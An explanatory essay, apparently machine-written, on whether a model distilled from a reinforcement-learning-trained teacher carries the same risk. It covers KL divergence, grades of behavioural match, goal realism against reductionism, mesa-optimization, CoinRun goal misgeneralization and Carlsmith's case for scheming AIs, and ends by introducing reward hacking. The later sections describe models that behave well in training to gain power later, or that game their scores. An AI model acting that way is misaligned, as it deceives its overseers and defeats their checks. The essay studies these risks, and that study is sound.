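# Whether models that behave alike but were trained differently pose equal risk

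## What it means for two models to match

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its input-output function gives the probability of each possible output for every input. A model's training history is the sequence of data, objectives and starting weights that produced it, and different histories can produce much the same function. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much this history matters when two models' outputs match. Some hold that only outputs can do harm, so models with the same outputs are equally dangerous. Others hold that training shapes a model's goals, and that models with different goals can give the same answers. A more modest position is that the history is evidence about behavior that nobody has tested.

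Distillation brings out the disagreement. A developer takes a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and improves it by reinforcement learning, which means scoring its attempts at a task. The developer then distills this model, the teacher, into a fresh copy of the base model, the student, by training the student to imitate the teacher. A student that is as close to its teacher as training can make it is a distilled copy. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the AI company, describes this experiment. The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an openly available base model, on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base. Reinforcement learning took 70 updates to reach its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the student reached the same score in fewer than 10.

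AI companies also routinely train one model to copy others, so the model the public uses may well be a copy. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilling more than ten of these teachers into a single student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that the teachers in this year's model reports are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model.

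### The two training signals

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The developer takes a problem with a known answer, samples a group of solutions from the model, and has a program mark each one. The developer then updates the model's weights to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) gives a typical marking scheme: 1 for a correct solution in the right format, −0.5 for a wrong one in the right format, and −1 for anything in the wrong format. The trainer subtracts the group's average from each mark and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts earn 1, −0.5, −0.5 and −1. The average is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so the adjusted marks are about +1.67 for the correct attempt, about −0.33 for each of the two wrong ones, and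 −1 for the badly formatted one.

If every attempt fails in the same way, the model learns nothing from the rewards, so the method needs a starting model that already succeeds occasionally. The rewards also aren't based on the intermediate steps of a solution. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, with rewards only for correct answers and proper format, so any reasoning that led to a correct answer became more likely, even if the reasoning was bad.

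In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's outputs instead of from a marking program. In the simplest version, the teacher writes out solutions, the developer discards the wrong ones, and the student learns to predict the remaining text token by token. In a richer version, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token at each position, including the tokens the teacher didn't pick. But if the student trains only on text the teacher wrote, one early mistake can lead it into situations its training never covered, where its errors compound.

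On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text and using the teacher's probabilities to score it. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that a token's score is positive where the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student did, and negative where the teacher gives it a lower one. Thinking Machines compares the training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won, imitation of finished text is like watching a grandmaster, and on-policy distillation is like having each of your moves graded. DeepSeek combines the versions by scoring the student's own text with the teachers' full probabilities.

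On-policy distillation is closer to reinforcement learning than the word "imitation" suggests. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, show that its objective is equivalent to maximizing a reward, the logarithm of the teacher's probability for each token, plus a bonus for keeping the student's choices varied. Thinking Machines runs it on a reinforcement learning script. In the opening case, then, the two training histories differ less in the kind of update than in the source of the score. The teacher's score came from a check on the answer, and the student's came from another model's probabilities. Anyone who thinks reinforcement learning is inherently dangerous has to say whether the danger comes from the kind of update or the source of the score.

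### Measuring the gap

The usual measure of the distance between two models' outputs is KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same tokens v, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )

with the sum running over all tokens. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no". The student gives them 0.5 and 0.5, the teacher 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms the student's divergence from the teacher is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1), which comes to −0.29 + 0.80, or 0.51. If training brings the student to 0.89 and 0.11, the divergence falls to about 0.0005.

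The order of P and Q matters. If the teacher came first, the starting figure in this example would be 0.37. On-policy distillation normally puts the student first, which is called reverse KL, and so penalizes the student for putting probability where the teacher puts little. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the divergence for a whole response splits exactly into a sum of such terms, one per token, averaged over text that the student writes.

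A divergence near zero doesn't rule out large differences in how often two models give a rare answer. If the teacher answers "no" once in a thousand times and the student once in a million, the reverse KL is only about 0.001, although the teacher gives that answer a thousand times as often. Common shortcuts make the measure even less sensitive to such differences. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) both compute the divergence over only the 16 tokens with the highest probability under the student. Training therefore never directly raises the probability of a token that is likely under the teacher but improbable under the student. DeepSeek accepts the extra computation and uses the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

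### Four grades of match

To call two models matched says little until one names the inputs on which their outputs agree. It helps to separate four grades.

1. **The same scores on a test set.** The models earn equal marks on a stated set of questions. They may still get different questions wrong.
2. **Near-identical outputs on ordinary inputs.** On the sort of text that users commonly send, the models assign almost the same probabilities, and the average KL divergence is close to zero.
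3. **Identical outputs on every input.** The models have one and the same input-output function. "Every input" takes in attacks, gibberish, and any trigger, meaning a feature of the input that switches on behavior otherwise absent.
4. **Identical outputs on every input, and after any identical further training.** Give both models the same new data in the same order, and they still agree everywhere.

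The fourth grade is stricter than the third because models that agree on every input today may behave differently after the same further training. Training changes a model's weights, and different weights can compute the same function.

Testing alone cannot establish the third grade of match because there are too many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ inputs of just ten tokens. A developer can guarantee an exact match by copying the weights file, but the two models then share a single training history, so comparing them can't show whether different training changes the risk.

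### What distillation achieves

Real distillation often reaches or nearly reaches the first grade. It approximates the second when the student and teacher started from the same weights and the inputs resemble the training problems. No experiment described here shows it reaching the third.

Researchers had reason to doubt that distilled models match their teachers well before the current methods existed. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that image classifiers could make very different predictions from their teachers even when they had the capacity to match them perfectly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) studied self-distillation, where the student has the same architecture as the teacher, and found that the two models' top predictions always agreed less than 100% of the time.

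Language models with a common starting point match more closely. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the reverse KL between student and teacher fell to nearly zero. But it was measured on text the student wrote during training, so it is evidence of a match on mathematics problems and not much else. A benchmark score can also be weak evidence that two models match. In a follow-up, the company repeated the distillation with one calculus problem as the only prompt, and the student still reached approximately the teacher's AIME score.

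Cui and colleagues report a similar near-match between a small model and a teacher that other developers had made from it by reinforcement learning. Distillation raised the student's score on three years of AIME problems from 20.9% to 37.1%, against the teacher's 39.3%, and the two models' solutions were similar in length. Li and colleagues compared the same two models' next-token distributions. Before distillation, 72% of the student's most likely tokens were also among the teacher's most likely; afterwards, more than 91% were. These shared tokens carried 97 to 99% of the probability. The remaining one to three percent at each step was on tokens outside the shared set, and a long solution has thousands of steps.

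The result can be much worse when the teacher and student don't start from the same weights. Cui and colleagues also tested this case, distilling a 4-billion-parameter model into a smaller base model. The student's accuracy rose slightly, but 99.4% of its responses ran until they hit the length limit and 38% became severely repetitive. The teacher rarely wrote such text itself, but it assigned high probability to the student's repetitive attempts, and training amplified them.

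Even when two models start from the same base, they match less closely on problems outside the range used in training. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by the number of operations. They trained a small base model on problems of 2 to 10 operations, made a teacher from it by reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14, and distilled that teacher into another copy of the base. On problems of 11 to 14 operations, the student achieved 93 to 96% of the teacher's improvement over the base model. On problems of 15 to 17 operations, which neither model had trained on, it achieved 76 to 86%.

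The same researchers then repeated the experiment at a realistic size, with Qwen3-8B. The students reached 97% of their teachers' average score on the easier benchmarks. On harder competition problems, the teachers scored an average of 11.4 points below the base model that they and the students had started from, while the students scored only 8.6 points below it. The researchers sorted the benchmarks partly by where the teachers still performed well, so the exact figures depend on that choice. These experiments tested mathematical skill, not whether a student also picks up traits that nobody meant to pass on.

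### Matching answers and matching reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, but most of the scores above don't measure that reasoning. The grader in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for instance, compares the boxed final answer with the correct one. Two models can therefore get the same score with quite different reasoning.

Two models can match on scores but differ in their reasoning. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a distillation that passed on a teacher's shorter reasoning while the student's performance held steady, so the student before and after training would match on scores but differ in nearly all the reasoning it wrote. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relation between how well a student performs and how far it agrees with its teacher. In some cases the student has no visible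 reasoning to match, as in *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), where the teachers supply their public solution text but their reasoning stays hidden.

Reasoning is part of a model's output, so models that are identical on every input must also produce the same reasoning. For the two weaker grades, anyone claiming a match has to specify whether it covers the reasoning or only the answers. This matters for safety because developers read the reasoning for signs of trouble that the answer would not reveal.

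### Risk

Risk here means the expected harm from deploying a model. For each input x that might reach the model, and each output y it might give, multiply three things and add up the results:

risk = Σ (probability of x) · (probability of y given x) · (harm done by y in that situation)

The inputs include those that attackers devise. If outsiders can train the model further, as they can when a company publishes the weights, the sum must also include the versions of it they are likely to make.

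On this definition, whether models with different training histories pose equal risk depends on the grade of match. Equal test scores are weak evidence of equal risk, since most tests do not measure harm. If two models give nearly identical outputs on ordinary inputs, the common terms of their sums are nearly equal, but the rare terms may still differ, and a rare term can dominate the sum if the harm is large enough. Over ten million requests, the teacher in the "yes" and "no" example would give the rare answer about 10,000 times and the student about 10 times. Identical outputs on every input make the two sums equal, provided that the models face the same inputs and nobody trains either one further. The fourth grade also covers identical further training. The distilled copies that developers now make reach the second grade at best, so the rare terms still have to be estimated, and a model's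 training history might help with that estimate.

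## The view that only outputs matter

A deployed model can harm people only through its outputs, such as text that someone reads or code that a computer runs. If two models give the same outputs with the same probabilities, it is hard to see how one could be more dangerous than the other, however differently they were trained. Under the right conditions, this argument for ignoring training history amounts to a proof.

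### Equal outputs, equal events

AI agents seem to be the hardest case for this view. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. It changes its surroundings as it works, so a hidden difference between two agents might seem to have time to affect their behavior.

If models A and B have the same input-output function, every possible transcript has the same probability with A as with B. The transcript, h, is everything a model has read and written so far. At each step, model A writes an output y with probability A(y | h). The environment, meaning the users, tools and attackers that the model deals with, then supplies a new input x with probability E(x | h, y). The proof is by induction on the number of steps.

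1. Before either model has written anything, the transcript holds only the first input. That comes from the environment, so its probability is the same for both models.
2. Suppose that every transcript of t steps is equally probable with A and with B. With A, the probability that a transcript h occurs and then continues with y and x is

P(h, y, x) = P(h) · A(y | h) · E(x | h, y)

For model B, B(y | h) replaces A(y | h). The first factor is the same for both models by assumption, the second because the models have the same input-output function, and the third because the environment responds to identical text. So every transcript of t + 1 steps is also equally probable under both models.

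The result therefore holds for any number of steps, and the expected harm is also equal. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) uses the same kind of product to give the probability of a sequence of states and actions, with a longer version for environments the agent only partly observes.

If A has a secret plan and B doesn't, the plan can do harm only by changing the probability of some output. If it leads A to write something at step 500 that B would not have written, then the two models give different outputs for the same transcript, so they never matched.

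The third factor rests on the assumption that nobody treats the two models differently. If a company trusts A's training more and gives only A access to its bank account, the risks are no longer equal. The derivation also leaves out effects that don't go through outputs, such as the electricity a model uses or the theft of its weights.

Real copies match only approximately, but the argument weakens gradually as the match gets worse. If, for every transcript, the two models' probabilities for any set of outputs differ by at most ε, then over T steps the probability of any event differs by at most T · ε. With an ε of one in 100,000 and 1,000 steps, the difference is at most one percentage point, which may be acceptable if the event is a spelling mistake but not if it is a catastrophe. The limit ε also has to hold for every transcript the models might reach, whereas developers report KL divergences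 averaged over ordinary text.

### Goals as patterns in behavior

The derivation implies that a difference in models' goals affects risk only if it changes some output. Many people still feel that a model with a bad goal must be more dangerous than one without. The derivation is compatible with models having internal goals, but some philosophers and AI researchers go further and hold that having a goal is itself a matter of behaving in certain ways.

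The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this idea its best-known form. Taking what he calls the intentional stance toward something means assuming that it acts rationally, working out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. The easiest way to predict a chess program, for example, is to assume that it wants to win. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires just means being reliably predictable in this way. Two models with the same input-output function are equally predictable from the intentional stance, so on his view they have the same goals.

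In 2020 Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, applied this idea to goal-directedness, the property of following a goal. Researchers in the field want to know whether useful AI systems have to be goal-directed, and whether less goal-directed ones would be safer. Shimi reasoned that safety and usefulness depend only on what a system does, so goal-directedness should too. Otherwise two equally safe systems could differ in the property that is supposed to predict their safety. He concluded that two systems that behave alike in every possible environment are equally goal-directed, even if one is a giant lookup table and the other has a little person inside. On this view, looking inside a system is usually the only practical way to work out how it will behave, but it doesn't define what a goal is.

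One of Shimi's readers pointed out a gap in the argument by comparing goal-directedness with anger. Anger helps predict whether someone will throw a punch, but an angry person may be too tired to fight, and a calm person may throw punches in a boxing match. A cause of behavior can therefore help predict behavior without being definable in terms of it. Another reader likewise argued that goals produce behavior, so the fact that safety depends on behavior doesn't show that goals consist of it. Shimi accepted that his argument probably failed as stated, though he still held that identical behavior means identical goal-directedness.

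Another objection used the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. The full program searches through many continuations of a game. One of its components, the value network, judges positions without searching, and according to the objector it also plays very well by itself. Someone watching the games might struggle to tell that the two work differently, but knowing that one of them searches helps to predict what each will do in positions nobody has seen it play. The objection doesn't affect the derivation, because the two systems have different input-output functions, but it does show why someone who has seen only some of a system's behavior would want to know how it works internally.

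Shimi later took much the same position. In his restatement, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he calls the earlier post confused and denies being a behaviorist, someone who rejects talk of mental states altogether. He still thinks researchers mainly need to understand the range of behaviors that goal-directed systems show. But he also sees value in asking what a system could justifiably believe given its training data and learning algorithm, which brings training history back in as evidence.

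### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, turned this philosophical position into a claim about what training produces. In a 2024 essay, they dispute an argument that training is likely to produce schemers, AIs that behave well in order to gain power later. They think the argument depends on goal realism, the view that goals are a basic part of what explains an AI's behavior. On this view, an AI has something like a slot that holds its goal and a separate engine that works out how to achieve it. Belrose and Pope instead defend goal reductionism, the view that training gives an AI a large collection of habits, each active in certain contexts, and that "goal" is a word people use to summarize the resulting behavior.

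They argue partly from engineering: training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable parts, so they see little reason for training to produce a separate part that holds a goal. They also argue that a system's internal goal may be a poor guide to what it does. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They expect that a planner with a huge number of plans to choose from would pick one that happens to exploit a flaw in the second program's scoring, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's management into canceling surgery. This is a thought experiment, and the prediction depends on how the second program learned to score plans.

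Belrose and Pope's third argument starts from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's claim that natural selection cannot settle whether a frog aims at flies or at little black dots, because both aims make it snap at the same things. They think there is no hidden fact to settle. In their view, evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and training only has to do the same for AIs.

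The reductionists Belrose and Pope hold that virtually all AI training, including reinforcement learning, pushes a model to imitate some distribution of behavior. In reinforcement learning, the model imitates its own better attempts and moves away from its worse ones. If they are right, a model trained with reinforcement learning has no special kind of goal that a copy distilled from it lacks. Reductionists can still consider training history, as Belrose and Pope do when they predict an AI's goals from the behavior in its training data.

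The essay drew many published replies. One respondent argued that humans seem to have internal goals, and that reductionism does nothing to weaken this impression. The respondent granted that "goal slot" may not describe a human mind well, but argued that some change to a person's brain could make that person consistently pursue different ends. People also scheme against overseers who chose them for their good behavior. Anyone who argues that AIs won't have such goals must therefore explain why the argument doesn't apply to humans. The human case shows that a mind can have internal goals, but not whether current training methods produce such minds. The same respondent had some sympathy for the view that the first AIs able to transform society won't have hidden internal goals.

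That author also sketched a program with a literal goal slot. The program generates many possible actions, predicts the consequences of each, scores the predictions with one small component, and takes the action with the highest score. Replacing the scoring component would change the program's goal. Two such programs with different scoring components could still choose the same actions throughout training, and the arguments about scheming in the next section start from this possibility.

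Another reader questioned the claim that evolution and training only have to produce good behavior in the situations a system is likely to meet. Evolution shaped humans to reproduce in past environments, yet fertility has fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China. Humans once behaved as though they aimed to have descendants, but stopped when conditions changed. Similarly, a frog that aims at flies behaves identically to one that aims at black dots until someone releases black dots that aren't flies. A strict reductionist can answer that the two frogs always had different dispositions and therefore different goals, but this answer relies on their behavior in every possible situation, which no observer has seen.

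Belrose and Pope also complained that goal realism leads only to unfalsifiable speculation. A reader replied that this would be true only if researchers never develop tools good enough to find goals inside a network. Researchers still disagree about whether such tools are possible. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find problems both in inferring goals from behavior and in searching for them in a model's internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) takes the opposite position and proposes intervening on a system to test whether it has a mechanism that stores a goal or only appears to have one. If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, a developer comparing two models' risks can't objectively measure their goals.

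### What competence implies about a model's internals

Two equally capable models may have to be fairly similar internally. For example, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whatever its architecture and however it was trained.

The theorem applies to a simplified environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees which state it is in. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals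 in its longest sequence.

The remaining assumption is competence. For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ is zero for a perfect agent. Let p be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Then someone who can only give the agent goals and watch what it does can estimate p with an error of at most

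√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If p is 0.5, a perfect agent with n = 51 reveals p to within 0.1, and one with n = 5,001 reveals it to within 0.01. An agent that guarantees only half the best possible chance of success needs n = 101 to reveal p to within 0.1.

The method gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 30% of the time, and an observer wants to learn this figure from the robot's choices alone. The observer tells the robot to push the door ten times and to commit with its first move to one of two bets: that the door will open at most r times, or more than r times. When r is 2, "more than 2" is the better bet, with a probability of about 62%. When r is 3, "at most 3" is better, at about 65%. A perfect robot therefore changes its bet when r goes from 2 to 3, which reveals that the door opens about three times in ten. More pushes give a more precise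 estimate.

The result requires an agent that plans ahead. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only goals about the next state can achieve them perfectly without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. They then tested the extraction method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's competence assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

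Language models usually choose their outputs at random and see only part of their surroundings, so the original theorem doesn't cover them. Cifuentes extends it to agents that act randomly, provided δ is below one half, and to environments the agent sees only in part. The second extension is weaker than it sounds, because the goals in its proof refer to states the agent may be unable to see, and an agent can achieve them by moving mostly at random after its first choice. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to achieve them quickly.

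The theorem gives some support to the view that only outputs matter. If a model trained with reinforcement learning and its distilled copy can both achieve a wide range of long goals, both must have learned how their environment works, so the copy isn't just imitating outputs. But the disagreement about training is mostly about models' goals, and the theorem only constrains what they know. Its agents receive their goals from outside, so their competence isn't evidence about whether they also have goals of their own. The theorem is also least informative about rare events. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent may never have learned very unlikely transitions, so two equally competent agents could differ on them.

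### Block's lookup table

Richens and colleagues add that their proof doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan. Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He uses a thought experiment to show that two systems could respond identically to everything anyone might say to them, even if one were fully intelligent and the other had no intelligence at all.

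Block imagines a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every possible one-hour conversation in which the machine's side sounds like an ordinary person. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would convince any judge for an hour, although all it does is search a list. Block concludes that behavior alone, actual or potential, is never enough for intelligence.

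Pelczar does not accept this. *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* replaces the list with a computer full of spreadsheets that controls a human body in place of its brain. The computer looks up the signals from the body's senses in the first column, sends the muscles the signals in the second, and opens the sheet named in the third. The spreadsheets make the body behave exactly as it would have with its original brain. Pelczar argues that a brain's cognitive properties depend only on how its outputs relate to its inputs, so any system that relates them in the right way thinks, whatever happens inside it.

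Whether Block is right that his lookup table understands nothing doesn't affect its risk, so someone who agrees with him could still refuse to connect it to a power station. If an intelligent system would talk an employee into revealing a password, the table would print the same words and the employee would reveal the same password. The derivation applies to the table too, because it doesn't depend on how a system produces its outputs.

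The method Richens and colleagues use to extract an accurate world model from an agent would also work on a lookup table, if the table listed competent actions for enough long goals. Broad competence therefore requires a system to contain certain information about its environment, but it doesn't determine how the system processes that information.

Nobody could build such a table for a language model, though, because there are far too many possible inputs. A real model has to compute replies to new inputs, and its internal workings determine those replies. One of Shimi's critics went further and doubted that anyone could build two generally intelligent systems with exactly the same behavior unless they were doing basically the same thing inside. If that is right, models that behave exactly alike would also be basically alike inside, and even people who care about internal goals could accept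 that those models pose equal risk. Models with different internals would also probably give different outputs on some inputs.

### What the argument needs

The derivation requires two models to agree only on every transcript that could come up in deployment, so a difference on gibberish is harmless if nobody ever types it. But attackers choose their inputs to find differences, and a popular model receives far more inputs than its developer can test. Existing copies fail to match the original model even on ordinary problems. In the arithmetic experiment by Wang and colleagues, the student fell short of its teacher, especially on problems longer than those used in training.

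The argument also holds only if both models' weights stay fixed. Notes that an agent saves for itself are not a problem, because they become part of the transcript when the agent rereads them. Further training is a problem because it changes the input-output function. A developer can meet this condition by freezing the weights and keeping them secret, but a company that publishes them cannot.

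## The view that training shapes a model's goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a maze-running AI to show how a model can perform well in training while aiming at something its developers never intended. The AI earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. It becomes very good at the task, but its record doesn't reveal whether it learned to seek doors or red things, because both goals lead to the same moves in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red boxes, the two goals lead to different places.

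People who think that training shapes a model's goals argue that many internal goals fit the same training behavior. An internal goal is a state inside the model that represents an outcome and steers the model toward it. If good behavior in training doesn't determine which goal a model acquires, other features of its training must, namely the situations it was trained on, their order, the instructions it was given and its starting weights. Two models could then pass every test even though one of them has a goal that leads to harm in a situation the tests left out.

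This argument doesn't contradict the proof that models with the same input-output function are equally dangerous. A model that seeks doors and one that seeks red things behave alike only in mazes with red doors, and the argument is about all the other mazes.

### Learned optimization

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose from its own objective. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a cap that would, but the cap itself does no searching. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective stored inside it. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behavior. Block's lookup table would not be one, however intelligent its replies.

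Training is an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights for ones that score well. If the model it finds also carries out a search, that model is a second optimizer with its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the model a mesa-optimizer. In reinforcement learning, the base optimizer's objective is usually the expected reward. Nobody writes the model's objective, called the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective training happens to find that produces good scores.

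They summarize the relation in two lines:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[ O_base(π_θ) ]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and π_θ for its policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do. In the first line, training picks the weights whose policy best serves the base objective, O_base. In the second, the model follows the policy that best serves its own objective, O_mesa. Training compares policies without measuring O_mesa directly, so all objectives that lead to the same policy on the training data score equally well.

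Training may fail to produce the right goal even when the data could identify it. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that the reward depends on the lamp. A model whose goal is to press the button and a model whose goal is to light the lamp will both press the button as often as they can. The reward arrives with the light rather than the press, which is evidence that the lamp is the right goal. But training selects models by their outputs, which are the same for both.

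Other mismatches could appear later and for different reasons. A cleaning robot whose goal is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean floors during training, then vacuum the soil out of a potted plant when it finds one. Another robot might want as little stuff as possible to exist, and clean only because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It would stop cleaning once it learned otherwise, although its goal had not changed. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a model that understands what its training rewards and performs well as a means to some other end.

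Hubinger and colleagues also suggest features of training that could affect the outcome. A bias toward simple solutions should favor models that search, because a search procedure is a compact way to produce complicated behavior. A penalty on computing time should work against such models, but it could also favor crude goals that take little computation to pursue. These are hypotheses, and the researchers say that the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers are very poorly understood. In their main example of a network that plans, the designers built in the planning.

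On this view, once training ends, a model's outputs depend on its internal workings and no longer on the base objective. A past reward can affect future behavior only through the changes it made to the weights.

### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced a real version of the red-door problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. A program generated the levels, so the agents couldn't succeed by memorizing a few of them, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

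The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, no longer pursuing what had looked like its goal.

An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, so the raw score understates this failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could plausibly account for the difference.

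When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it wherever it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar effect from spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level. On an ordinary level, with the coin at the far end, an agent that heads for the coin and one that heads right behave much the same, but a difference in a few of every hundred training levels is enough to determine what they do when the coin moves.

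Langosco and colleagues also tried to find out what the agent had learned instead. They had trained it using an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is coming and so guides the actor's training. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Next they made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there. Instead, the actor went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it reached it. The critic had learned to associate the wall with reward, while the actor had learned to go right, although they had trained together on the same levels. In distillation, one network also learns from another's scores, so a network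 that performs well on those scores may not have learned what they track.

These results show that training history can determine how a model behaves when more than one behavior is consistent with its training. They don't show that the agent had an internal goal. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" for a pattern in behavior, and they state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. A goal reductionist like Belrose or Pope could say that the agent had a habit of going right, and that calling the habit a goal doesn't explain anything further.

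### Whether the route affects the result

A language model, unlike a CoinRun agent, may know a good deal about how developers train and test models. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) argues that if such a model also had long-term goals, a wide variety of them could lead it to scheme, behaving well in training to gain power later. Its good performance would then be very little evidence of which goal it had. He estimates about a 25% chance that scheming is a substantial part of why a model performs well, if the model is goal-directed, somewhat above human level, aware of its situation, and trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks.

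Some of Carlsmith's arguments depend on the path training takes. Training changes weights in small steps, each building on the last, and the order of the steps may or may not affect the result. Carlsmith cites 2020 work by Mingard and colleagues suggesting that, at least in some settings, training gives roughly the same result as repeatedly drawing random weights until one set performs well. If that holds generally, the path doesn't matter. Evolution, by contrast, does depend on its path, because it can only modify organisms that already exist, which may be why animals don't have wheels.

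The evidence on whether a model's training path matters is mixed. Carlsmith mentions an experiment in which researchers trained BERT, an early language model, several times on the same data and found that the resulting models sometimes generalized very differently. This is some evidence that starting weights matter, but it doesn't show that the order of learning does. Carlsmith guesses that the path matters, and he thinks scheming is more likely if it does.

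Carlsmith describes two paths to a schemer. On the first, a model happens to acquire an ambitious long-term goal because pursuing it coincided with good scores. Later the model learns enough about its situation to see that performing well would protect the goal. Because it then performs well, training does little to change the goal. Carlsmith takes this story seriously but thinks its first step is weak. Curiosity or power may be useful within many training tasks, but that gives a model no reason to pursue them after the task ends. Developers could also penalize such behavior before the model understands its situation. However, they might not think of every dangerous goal, and a model trained on much of what people have written may nearly understand its situation from the start.

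On the second path, training itself turns a harmless model into a schemer. When the model comes to understand its training, its goals probably don't yet earn the highest possible reward. Training could raise the reward by giving the model a long-term goal and letting it work out that high reward serves that goal. It may do so if this is the smallest change that works. Carlsmith replies that by then the model also has the concepts it needs to pursue reward for its own sake, or to pursue the task its developers specified. Either change would also raise the reward, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to think that turning the model into a schemer takes the smallest change.

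He also thinks that a direct comparison probably favors models that don't scheme, because schemers spend effort on extra reasoning, such as checking whether it is time to act. He thinks a schemer is most likely to arise if training happens to produce a suitable goal early and that goal then becomes fixed. Two runs with the same data and the same final scores could therefore produce models with different goals because of a chance event early in training.

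The argument also applies outside reinforcement learning. Carlsmith uses "reward" for whatever feedback determines the updates, and says that his discussion also covers models trained in other ways. In distillation, a student model scores well by matching its teacher, and in principle it could do so for ulterior reasons. If a model's goals depend on the path its training took, a distilled copy need not share its teacher's goals, because it reached the same answers by a different path, but the argument doesn't imply that the copy's goals would be safer.

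### The same cheating under different instructions

The CoinRun agents were small and played one game. In more recent experiments, language models whose training histories differed in a single feature behaved differently in situations far from the training task. These experiments concern reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task, such as by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

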